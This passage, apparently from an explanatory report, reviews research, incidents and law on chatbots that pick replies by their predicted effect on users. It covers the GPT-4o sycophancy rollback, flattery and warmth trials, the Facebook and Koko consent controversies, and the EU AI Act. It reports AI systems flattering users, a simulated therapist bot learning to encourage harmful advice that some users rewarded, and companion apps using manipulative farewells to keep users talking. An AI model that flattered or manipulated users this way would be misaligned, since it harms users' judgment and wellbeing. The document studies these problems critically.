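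All these users were simulated. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback isn't realistic for every setting, but argue that their result requires only a small minority of real people to reward bad advice. They expected planning over longer conversations to increase the harm, but training over ten steps was unstable and did not increase it markedly.

OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users a few months later. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main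 reward, which had limited flattery. Because the company made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of those positive results, and later called that the wrong decision. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to hold back models that behave badly even when users like them.

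GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT, but other models flatter users too. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a comparison in which several models gave more flattering advice than people recruited online did. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants found the chatbot more flattering than the human adviser, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

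That result seems to conflict with the 2026 persuasion study, in which a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. The results probably differ because the fundraising chatbot had instructions to persuade people to give, while the other was meant to advise. What people do may depend less on their trust in a chatbot than on what its developer has told it to achieve. Even the fundraising chatbot had no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

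### Feeling better and faring better

People act on personal advice from chatbots. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people who had talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to the title of their paper, this "does not improve their well-being". Researchers have looked for such an improvement in longer trials.

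Researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. After adjusting for time spent, they found that users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. That adjustment is questionable because the voices made people talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.4 by text.

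Participants who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they weren't assigned to use it more, so loneliness may have led them to do so. Discussing personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but slightly less dependence than free conversation.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to produce five chatbots that varied in warmth, from one that was cold and formal to one that acted like a friend. Each of 2,028 UK adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

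The warmer versions improved mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more than the colder ones. People also found them 11 points more engaging in the first session, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4. People with the warmer versions became more attached. They felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Emotional and social health after the month did not differ detectably, and the margins of error rule out an effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

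A developer who picked a version by its first-session ratings would have picked a warm one and misjudged how much people would enjoy it later. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of people came to like the chatbot less while missing it more. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warmer version instead of a colder one. People assigned to talk about their feelings also ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics.

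### Flattery and other people

Reply B flatters the novelist, and many users like flattery from a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair the conflict afterward, but they trusted the chatbot more, rated its replies more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain these results.

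In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants in three groups each had twelve conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had none. The conversations were about actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or going without sleep. People who used the flattering version felt more understood, felt better after each conversation and were more inclined to act on its advice.

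People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for people who used the neutral version, although they spent as much time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. Ibrahim and colleagues think part of it arose because people compared the chatbot with their friends and family, and felt almost as well understood by the chatbot. General mood was no better or worse among people who used the flattering version.

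In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to keep using the flattering one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. Letting users pick their chatbot's style therefore won't do much to reduce flattery. Flattery also seems to be most common where it could do the most damage to relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic analysis of real conversations that found it most often in relationship advice.

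Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Continued use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But users chose how much to use the chatbot, so people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it for company. The researchers corrected statistically for the almost two-thirds who didn't answer the second survey, but that correction can't rule out this explanation.

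The most encouraging trial tested Flourish, a wellness app whose chatbot adjusts its tone and suggestions to the user's mood and goals. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave 486 American students either the app or a place on a waiting list for six weeks. By the end, students with the app reported more positive emotions than those on the waiting list, by a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen slightly faster. Negative emotions, depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

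The app also prompts students to keep a journal, take walks and pay people compliments, so the benefit may have come from those activities rather than from how the chatbot chose its words. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that attention and expectation may explain some of the benefit. Two of them work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it.

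### Saying goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies played on the user's emotions to prolong the conversation. (The paper's abstract gives 43 percent.) Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, some said they would suffer, and some acted out holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz.

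The researchers found no such replies in the sixth app, Flourish. At the time it had no advertising and sold no extras, so it earned nothing by keeping a user talking. De Freitas's stake in the company is a reason for other researchers to repeat the test, although the two people who sorted the replies agreed on every one from Flourish.

To test these tactics, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a plain farewell from the companion, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. They stayed out of curiosity or, with other tactics, anger, rather than enjoyment. Three-quarters of those who replied to a manipulative farewell repeated that they wanted to leave.

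The most effective tactic, hinting at a secret, also met the least resistance. Only 4 percent of the people who answered the hint reacted negatively, compared with 33 percent of those whom the companion pretended to grab by the arm. A system trained to increase time spent and reduce complaints would learn to use the hint. It is unknown whether any of the apps learned their farewells this way, because a model could also pick up such lines from fiction about clingy lovers.

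### What the forecasts rest on

Researchers trained the persuasion predictor on real people's changes of opinion and tested its choices on other real people. PsychēChat and RLVER depend on simulated users, so their forecasts also rely on the assumptions that real people react as the simulated ones do and that a reaction that looks good is followed by an improvement in the person's life.

The first assumption is hard to judge from the systems' own scores. Wang and colleagues describe the moods and goals in their simulator as settings that control the conversation, "not measurements of a real user's mental state". Williams and colleagues tried a small Llama model as the user in one of their settings, found it too unrealistic and replaced it with GPT-4o-mini. Changing the model that plays the user can change which reply wins. PsychēChat's scores changed when its testers switched the model playing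 the client. Wang and colleagues mention two newer simulators that learn from real conversations, UserLM and HumanLM. HumanLM's developers trained it to match real users' responses. Learning from real conversations should make the first assumption safer, but it doesn't make the second any safer.

The trials bear on the second assumption. Suppose a simulator perfectly predicted how much better people would feel right after talking to each version of Kirk and colleagues' chatbot. Choosing by that prediction would select a warm version, which had no measurable effect on people's health after a month and left them more attached. The same method would select the flattering chatbot in the three-week trial. Both predictions of mood would be correct but useless for predicting lasting effects.

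A developer could try to forecast later wellbeing directly, but would need many people to learn from. To detect a difference between two replies reliably, a trial needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{16}{d^{2}}$$

people in each group, where $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. (This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level.) Replies C and D differ by 6 points on the six-month measure. If writers' scores had a standard deviation of 20, $d$ would be 0.3, and telling the two replies apart would take about 180 novelists in each group, all of them followed for half a year. Even then the result would be an average for novelists in general, and the system would have to assume that this one was typical.

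### Compared with what?

Whether a chatbot helps someone also depends on what she would have done without it. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* applies this point to the research on flattery. In one experiment, researchers told the less flattering chatbot to regard the user's behavior as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment shows that people are less willing to apologize after flattery than after condemnation, but not that a flattering chatbot is worse than a loyal friend, who may take the user's side just as readily.

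How helpful a chatbot appears depends on what it is compared with. Tappin describes an experiment in which 15 minutes with GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not reduce it. He also discusses Therabot, a therapy chatbot that reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a four-week trial. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and knowing that treatment exists but isn't available yet may make people feel worse.

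Suppose that without the chatbot, the novelist would have shown her chapter to a friend, and her wellbeing in six months would have been 66. Compared with that, reply C leaves her 4 points worse off and reply D leaves her 2 points better off. If she would instead have asked nobody and ended up at 50, C leaves her 12 points better off and D leaves her 18 points better off.

Comparing the replies with the alternative doesn't change their ranking, because it subtracts the same number from each forecast. A system can therefore always send its best reply and still harm its user. If A, B and C were the only candidates, it would send C, even though the novelist would have been better off with her friend. The system could detect this only if "show it to your friend" were one of the candidates. The alternative may also change as more people turn to chatbots. Tappin notes that the friend may be busy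 with one too.

The trials of wellbeing chose different alternatives, so their results don't add up to a single verdict on chatbots.

| Trial | What the comparison group did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Used ChatGPT in another mode or on other topics | Whether using it is better than not using it |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked to a colder version | How either version compares with time spent among friends |
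| Ibrahim and colleagues | Talked to a neutral version, for the result on social satisfaction | Whether friends who flatter have the same effect |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waited, with the usual campus support | Whether the chatbot, the activities or the attention helped |

None of these trials gave one group a chatbot with a wellbeing layer and another group the same chatbot without it. Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard only on simulated patients, so it is still unknown whether any such layer improves real users' lives over months.

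Even a long trial could miss the harm that Williams and colleagues found in simulation. If a layer lowered wellbeing by 20 points for 2 percent of users and left everyone else's unchanged, the average would fall by 0.4 points. With a standard deviation of 20, detecting that drop would take about 40,000 people in each group, unless the researchers had identified the vulnerable users beforehand and analyzed them separately.

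## What would the user have to agree to?

No trial has yet shown that choosing replies by their predicted effect improves people's lives, so a company can't promise the novelist that this practice will do her good. The company could still ask whether she wants it. It's less obvious whether the company has to ask, because people influence each other all day without permission.

### Influence without permission

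A friend who praises the novelist's chapter before criticizing it doesn't ask the novelist for consent first, and asking would seem odd. Even trickery can be innocent without explicit permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions plays that work on an audience's emotions and misdirection in sports, neither of which seems wrong. One explanation is that theatergoers and athletes know roughly what to expect. A developer could argue that people who ask a chatbot for an opinion likewise expect it to consider how they will take the answer.

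The argument for asking for the novelist's consent is that choosing replies by their predicted effect acts on her mind, using a forecast she can't see, for a goal she didn't set. But her friend could be doing the same, since the friend has privately guessed how she will react and may hope that she keeps her job. These features can't create a duty to ask unless something about the system makes them more serious.

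The system searches harder than a friend, who might try two or three phrasings in her head. Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbot ranked a dozen or more drafts at every turn. A chatbot with a faulty score also pushes all its users in the same direction, whereas a friend who misjudges the novelist misleads one person.

The system may also use private data. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors. In some conversations, the chatbot received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention the signals. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, opinions moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations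 with the data and 12 of 46 without. It is unclear how much the signals themselves contributed, because the chatbot was told to infer how people felt only when it had the data.

Finally, the novelist has far less information about the chatbot than it may have about her. She knows her friend's tastes and worries and can allow for them when the friend gives advice, but she sees only one reply from the chatbot and none of the candidates it rejected.

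None of these differences is decisive alone, since a bestselling book also influences millions of people and a mother also knows private things about her daughter. But ordinary influence is acceptable because both people can roughly tell what the other is doing and respond in kind, and together these differences remove much of that ability. The case for requiring consent is therefore weak when a chatbot picks the gentler of two honest drafts, and becomes stronger as the chatbot searches harder among possible replies, knows more about the user and pursues aims of its own.

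### What makes consent valid

Medical and research ethics usually require four things for valid consent. The first is *information*. The novelist would need to know that the system ranks replies by their predicted effect on her, what it is designed to improve, what data it uses, and whether it may withhold something she asks for. She wouldn't need to understand the algorithm in detail, just as a patient can consent to an operation without learning surgery.

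The second is *understanding*, because people often agree to things they haven't taken in. The third is *voluntariness*, which requires a real option to refuse. Wei and colleagues recommend offering a mode that really does no sensing, and a chatbot could offer one that doesn't rank replies by their effects. Without that option, someone attached to a companion chatbot might accept any condition to avoid losing it. The fourth is *capacity*, the ability to weigh the decision and make a choice.

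Manipulation makes consent less voluntary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid, though they agree much less about which influences are manipulative. Consent matters because it leaves the decision to the person it affects. A company that used hidden influence to get the novelist's consent would in effect be making that decision itself.

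A system that selects replies by their predicted effects could easily choose the wording of its own consent request to get the most acceptances. Suppose 60 percent of users would accept one wording and 85 percent another. For at least a quarter of users, the answer would depend on the wording. The second wording might be clearer, or it might put more pressure on users, and acceptance rates alone wouldn't show which. A company should therefore write the request itself, exclude it from the system's selection process, and let outsiders inspect it.

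### Facebook's emotion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content that 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the stream of posts by their friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the feed loaded, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random.

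People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The effects were tiny, from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that at Facebook's size even the smallest would mean hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But they measured what people wrote, and people can write more gloomily without feeling worse.

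The dispute was mostly about consent. Users had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts, and the paper described this as "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the experiment because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook also didn't have to follow the US rules for research on people. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, stood by the decision to publish but called it a matter of concern that Facebook's practices might not have fully met the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

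The appeal to the policy fails the information condition, because agreeing that a company may analyze what I write is different from agreeing that it may change what I read to see whether my writing becomes gloomier. People didn't know about the experiment, so they had no real chance to refuse to take part.

Scholars still disagree about the experiment. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites one who considers it morally acceptable and another who opposes it, and itself holds that Facebook manipulated and harmed the participants. The best defense is that News Feed always leaves out most posts and Facebook continually tests ways of choosing them. But as with Jones on the subway, the need to leave out some posts doesn't justify removing them for just any purpose. The objection about consent doesn't depend on the claim of harm, which is harder to support because the average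 effects were so small, although an average can hide larger effects on a few people.

Facebook hid posts based on the words in them, without predicting how any particular person would react. A chatbot that picks each reply for its predicted effect on one user's mood is more targeted, so accepting a general data policy is an even weaker form of consent to it.

### Koko

Koko is a nonprofit service through which people in distress receive short, anonymous messages from volunteers. In October 2022 it let volunteers edit, send or reject drafts written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. About 4,000 people received some 30,000 messages written with this help. In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that recipients had rated these messages significantly higher than those written by people alone. But he added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine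 ...", and that Koko had ended the test.

Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them. Edwards reported in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that critics objected to the lack of informed consent and asked whether an ethics board had approved the test. No board had, and Morris replied that the test would be exempt from consent requirements because he didn't plan to publish the results. That reply is weak because publishing doesn't change what happened to the recipients.

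His other reply, given to Gizmodo in *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, was stronger. He said that the "people" in his tweet were his own team, that Koko had explained the feature when users joined, and that each assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". In his statement *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), he also wrote that recipients saw this note every time.

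If so, Koko didn't hide the bot, but recipients may still have misunderstood the note. Edwards describes how people on the chat platform Discord asked for help by messaging a Koko bot, which asked them multiple-choice questions and passed their concerns to a volunteer. They could easily have taken "Koko Bot" to mean this intake program, especially since the service's introduction promised to connect them with "real people who truly get you". The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone using technology outside the standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, because people seeking such help are vulnerable.

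When Koko later gave users a choice, most opted out of AI help, according to *More people are turning to mental health AI chatbots* (Agarwal, 2024). Recipients scored the AI's messages higher, so ratings alone would have favored keeping it. How much people like what they receive is therefore poor evidence of what they would agree to.

### Forms of agreement

A company has several ways to ask, which differ in how much the user knows when she answers.

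| Form | What she agrees to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Whatever the company's policy allows | Few people read them, and refusing means losing the service |
| Standing consent | A kind of influence with a stated goal | It may come to cover things she never imagined |
| Advance instructions | A particular response to a future crisis | Someone has to judge when the crisis begins and ends |
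| Consent to each instance | This influence, now | It interrupts, and people stop reading repeated requests |
| Authorized deception | Some concealment, for a limited time | She can't evaluate what the company conceals |

*Standing consent* is agreement given in advance to a kind of influence, rather than to each instance of it. It is better informed when the goal is specific. If the novelist agrees that a chatbot may "improve my wellbeing", she lets the company decide what wellbeing is. If she asks it to slow her down before big decisions, she knows much better what she is letting it do. She should also be able to withdraw, but if she can do so instantly, her consent won't protect her in a weak moment, as with Alice, who told her assistant to refuse unhealthy food and later ordered a burger. One compromise is for a withdrawal to take effect the next day, which gives Alice time to reconsider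 without binding her to a choice she no longer wants.

Advance instructions are for times when a person expects to be unable to judge well. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Psychiatric advance directives let people say, while they are well, how they want others to treat them during an episode of illness. A user who has had psychotic episodes could tell a chatbot in advance that if she mentions a special mission, it should stop discussing the mission and urge her to call her sister.

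It is safer for the user to describe the trigger herself than to rely on the system's diagnosis, since some of the models that Aquilina and colleagues tested missed delusions or mistook distress for delusions. If the system followed her instruction after a false alarm, she would lose control while fully able to decide.

### Therapy and walking reminders

Psychotherapy is the most natural model for standing consent. A client doesn't approve each of her therapist's remarks, and the therapist may well choose them for their effect. At the start, they discuss what she wants to change and how the therapist works. She can ask why the therapist said something, revise the goals or leave at any time.

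The comparison with therapy fails in several ways. The client knows she is in therapy, while the novelist only wanted an opinion on a chapter. A therapist can notice that a client no longer agrees with the goals, but a system that maximizes a fixed score keeps pursuing that score regardless. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* also points out that a licensed therapist who harms a patient faces professional consequences that a chatbot does not, and that this gap is worst for adolescents. This matters for consent because a client who agrees to therapy is partly trusting the training and oversight behind the therapist.

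Trials of adaptive health messages are closer to effect-based selection. In HeartSteps, a series of studies of a walking app, adults agreed to carry a phone that could suggest some activity up to five times a day. A later version learned from each person's step counts when a suggestion was likely to make them walk more, so it chose messages by their predicted effect. The participants wanted to be more active and were fully aware that the app worked this way.

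Their consent was easier to give than the novelist's would be. People can see the aim of a suggestion to take a walk, and they can ignore the suggestion. Steps are also easy to count without deciding what kind of life counts as success. The participants' consent therefore doesn't show that people can meaningfully consent to a system that raises a wellbeing score, because the score itself is the most disputed part. The participants had also joined a study with ethical review and an end date, neither of which a commercial chatbot usually has.

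### Does telling people spoil the effect?

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges typically "work best in the dark". If he is right, a company would have to choose between asking users for informed consent to its influence and keeping that influence.

The evidence on defaults, which are options that take effect unless a person changes them, is mostly against him. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life medical care. For five treatments, one version of the form had comfort already selected and the other had prolonging life. When people didn't know about the defaults, 46.9 percent of choices favored comfort on the first version and 30.2 percent on the second, a gap of 17 points. When the researchers told people about the defaults beforehand, the gap was 10 points.

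Others learned about the defaults only afterward and then filled in a new form with nothing preselected. Their first form still influenced them, with a gap of 11 points. So if a company steers users first and explains afterward, the explanation may not undo the influence.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 23 publications and found that disclosing a nudge made it slightly more effective, by 0.12 standard deviations. Some corrections for publication bias reduce this effect to about zero, but the paper found no sign that disclosure weakened nudges. However, 88 percent of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field studies.

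Disclosure may also make so little difference because many people don't understand it. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, notes that in several studies only about half of the participants, or fewer, could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. A notice that half its readers misunderstand is also a poor basis for consent. Michaelsen suggests that protecting autonomy requires telling people at least that a nudge is present and what it is meant to make them do.

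Disclosure matters more when a chatbot argues with someone. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. The label added almost no information, since 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Opinions moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

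Those participants argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative. That may explain why chatbots differ from defaults. A default works partly by sparing people effort, and it still does so when they know about it, whereas knowing what a speaker wants gives people a reason to examine the argument. The notice also mentioned the order to conceal the goal, which must have looked bad, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the effect of mentioning it from that of the rest of the notice. A chatbot that openly tried to help its user might lose less of its influence.

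People may also feel less influenced even when the effect on them is just as strong. When Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing halfway through, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but they found no clear evidence that it changed opinions less than before. The announcement always came at the same stage, so fatigue or practice might explain the lower ratings.

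If an influence works only in secret, that is usually a reason to distrust it. Placebo research may be an exception, since a sugar pill may relieve pain partly because the patient expects a drug. The bioethicists David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed *authorized deception* for such studies. Researchers tell volunteers beforehand that the description of the study will be misleading in some respect and that they will learn the truth at the end, so volunteers who dislike this can decline. The psychologists Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested such a warning in 2010 and found that it didn't change the size of the placebo effect on pain.

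A chatbot could ask for similar permission, but a placebo study's safeguards would be hard to reproduce. An ethics board has judged the deception acceptable, the study ends, and volunteers seldom have to make a major decision during it. The novelist may resign before she gets any explanation, and Loewenstein and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation might not restore her original view.

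### People who can't consent

Doctors and researchers who work with children usually seek both a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, called assent, which counts for more as the child matures. A parent could approve a tutoring program that orders exercises by how much the child is likely to learn. A parent's permission for an AI to steer a teenager's moods or friendships would be much harder to justify, because a teenager has a growing claim to run that part of her life.

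Requiring permission can also exclude those who most need help, such as a teenager who is afraid of her parents. A service can offer her information and a crisis line without choosing replies by their predicted effect on her. It also needs people who can act in an emergency. When Common Sense Media's researchers simulated crises in Sonar and Alongside, two products that schools provide, a real person phoned the guardian listed on the test account and notified the school.

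A person with psychosis may still have the capacity to consent. Doctors judge capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, and someone with a delusion about her neighbors may understand how a chatbot selects replies. But if she believes that the chatbot is a spirit guide, she doesn't understand what she would be agreeing to. Telling her that it is an AI may not correct this. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that such notices don't prevent therapeutic chatbots from worsening users' condition over weeks or months, particularly if the users have a mental illness.

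When someone can't consent, a system can follow instructions she gave when she was well. If she left none, soft paternalism justifies brief steps to protect her and connect her with people who can help. It doesn't justify using her incapacity to optimize whatever the company likes. She should also learn what the system did once she can understand it.

### What the novelist could agree to

Reply C, which gives the full assessment with the strengths first, needs the least permission. A general notice that the chatbot considers how users will take its replies would be enough, as long as the chatbot answered truthfully if the user asked why it started with praise. If it had chosen the order by reading her pulse, it would need her consent to use that data.

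Reply B, which gives only the strengths, wouldn't work if the chatbot asked for her consent when it replied. If it told her that it was leaving out the weaknesses to cheer her up, she would know that there were weaknesses. She could agree in advance to hear only encouragement while she finished a draft, and many writers might want that. But she has now asked what the chatbot thinks and said that she is about to resign, so it should treat any such agreement as suspended, or at least remind her of it. Agreeing to a policy of "improving your mood" doesn't cover B.

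Reply D, which asks questions designed to make her postpone, would be acceptable if she had asked the chatbot to slow her down before big decisions. Her request would cover honest questions about her savings but not insinuations about her age, and the chatbot should still tell her that it is holding back its opinion. If she hadn't made such a request, the chatbot could say that it thinks she should wait, then ask her whether it can put some questions to her before she decides.

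Reply D might lose its lead if the system asked the novelist to agree. Suppose the novelist would score 50 on wellbeing in six months with no reply, so that D's 68 is a gain of 18 points. If openness halved that gain, as it roughly halved the political chatbot's influence, D would score 59. Reply C, at 62, would then be the better choice even by the system's own measure.

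## What do laws and companies' own rules require?

Most laws relevant to steering by chatbots apply whether or not the user agreed to it. The European Union bans manipulative AI if it is likely to do significant harm. China requires providers of some chatbots to look out for distressed users and intervene, while Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect their clients' emotions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for their own models restrict steering in ways that these laws don't.

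| Law | In force since | What it covers | What it does about steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | February 2, 2025 | AI systems in general | Bans manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm |
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | Therapy services | Keeps AI from treating clients or detecting their emotions |
| California companion-chatbot law | January 1, 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs | Requires referrals to crisis services |
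| China's interim rules | July 15, 2026 | Human-like services for emotional interaction | Require providers to detect distress and intervene |

### The European ban

A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Point (a) of the article concerns manipulation, and an AI system violates it only if three things are true:

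- The system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort someone's behavior materially. This means appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
- The result is significant harm to her or to other people, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

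The Act doesn't define "manipulative", so a court would face the same disagreement as the philosophers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe manipulative techniques as those that undermine a person's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The guidelines are meant to help authorities apply the Act consistently, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that they are not binding.

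On the Commission's reading, "purposefully" can cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques during training, for instance because human feedback rewarded them, even if no one at the company intended the manipulation. The therapist chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which learned to encourage the few users who rewarded bad advice, might qualify. This reading is close to Klenk's later view that a system's function can make its influence manipulative, whatever its engineers intended.

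The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A persuader is open about the aim, gives accurate and relevant information, and lets people judge it for themselves. Reply A, which gives the novelist the full assessment with the weaknesses first, fits this description. Reply C, which gives the same assessment in a gentler order, probably does too. Consent matters mainly as a sign that people know about the influence and can refuse it.

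The Act's preamble also protects lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment that follows medical standards and has the patient's explicit consent. That protection doesn't cover a chatbot giving an opinion on a novel. The Commission's guidelines also describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people live more healthily and quit smoking. The Commission concludes that this chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. The chatbot is therefore lawful under point (a), even though its techniques are subliminal.

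### Would the ban cover a wellbeing layer?

Suppose a wellbeing layer makes the novelist's chatbot send reply D, which gives no opinion and asks questions designed to make her postpone resigning. If the questions play on her self-doubt, the technique may well count as manipulative. She also makes a decision she would not otherwise have made, and if the questions unsettle her more than they inform her, they may appreciably impair her judgment.

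The case would probably fail on the harm requirement. D has the best six-month forecast of the four replies, and the novelist can still resign later. A delay could do serious harm if, for example, a publisher's offer was about to expire, but that harm would have to be reasonably likely. A layer that benefits its users would therefore probably fall outside the ban, even if it manipulates them. Renzo's complaint that D makes the novelist do the right thing for the wrong reason is irrelevant to this test.

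A company needs only to avoid likely significant harm, so the layer doesn't have to help anyone, either. This matters because no trial has shown that such layers improve people's lives.

Reply B, which gives only the chapter's strengths, carries more legal risk. If the novelist would have kept her job after hearing the weaknesses, B has led her to give up her income, and financial loss can count as significant harm. But if she would have resigned anyway, B has not changed her decision. A court would also consider what happened to her or was likely to happen, and a forecast of 45 out of 100 would be weak evidence.

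A company can't safely defend a layer by pointing to its average effect. The Act protects each person, so a layer that benefits most users but foreseeably leads a few into serious harm could still violate it. Point (b) of the same article also bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission applies the ban only to biometric data, such as a face, voice or pulse. A layer that reads a student's messages is therefore allowed under this ban, but one that used the heart-rate sensors from Wei and colleagues' experiment in a school would probably be banned.

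### China's duty to intervene

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other central government departments issued their interim rules on April 10, 2026. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the rules cover public services in China that simulate human personality and provide sustained emotional interaction. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that they exclude task-oriented uses such as customer service, work assistance and education. The rules would cover the novelist if she were confiding in a companion character, but probably not if she were using a writing tool. It is less clear whether they would apply to a general chatbot that does both.

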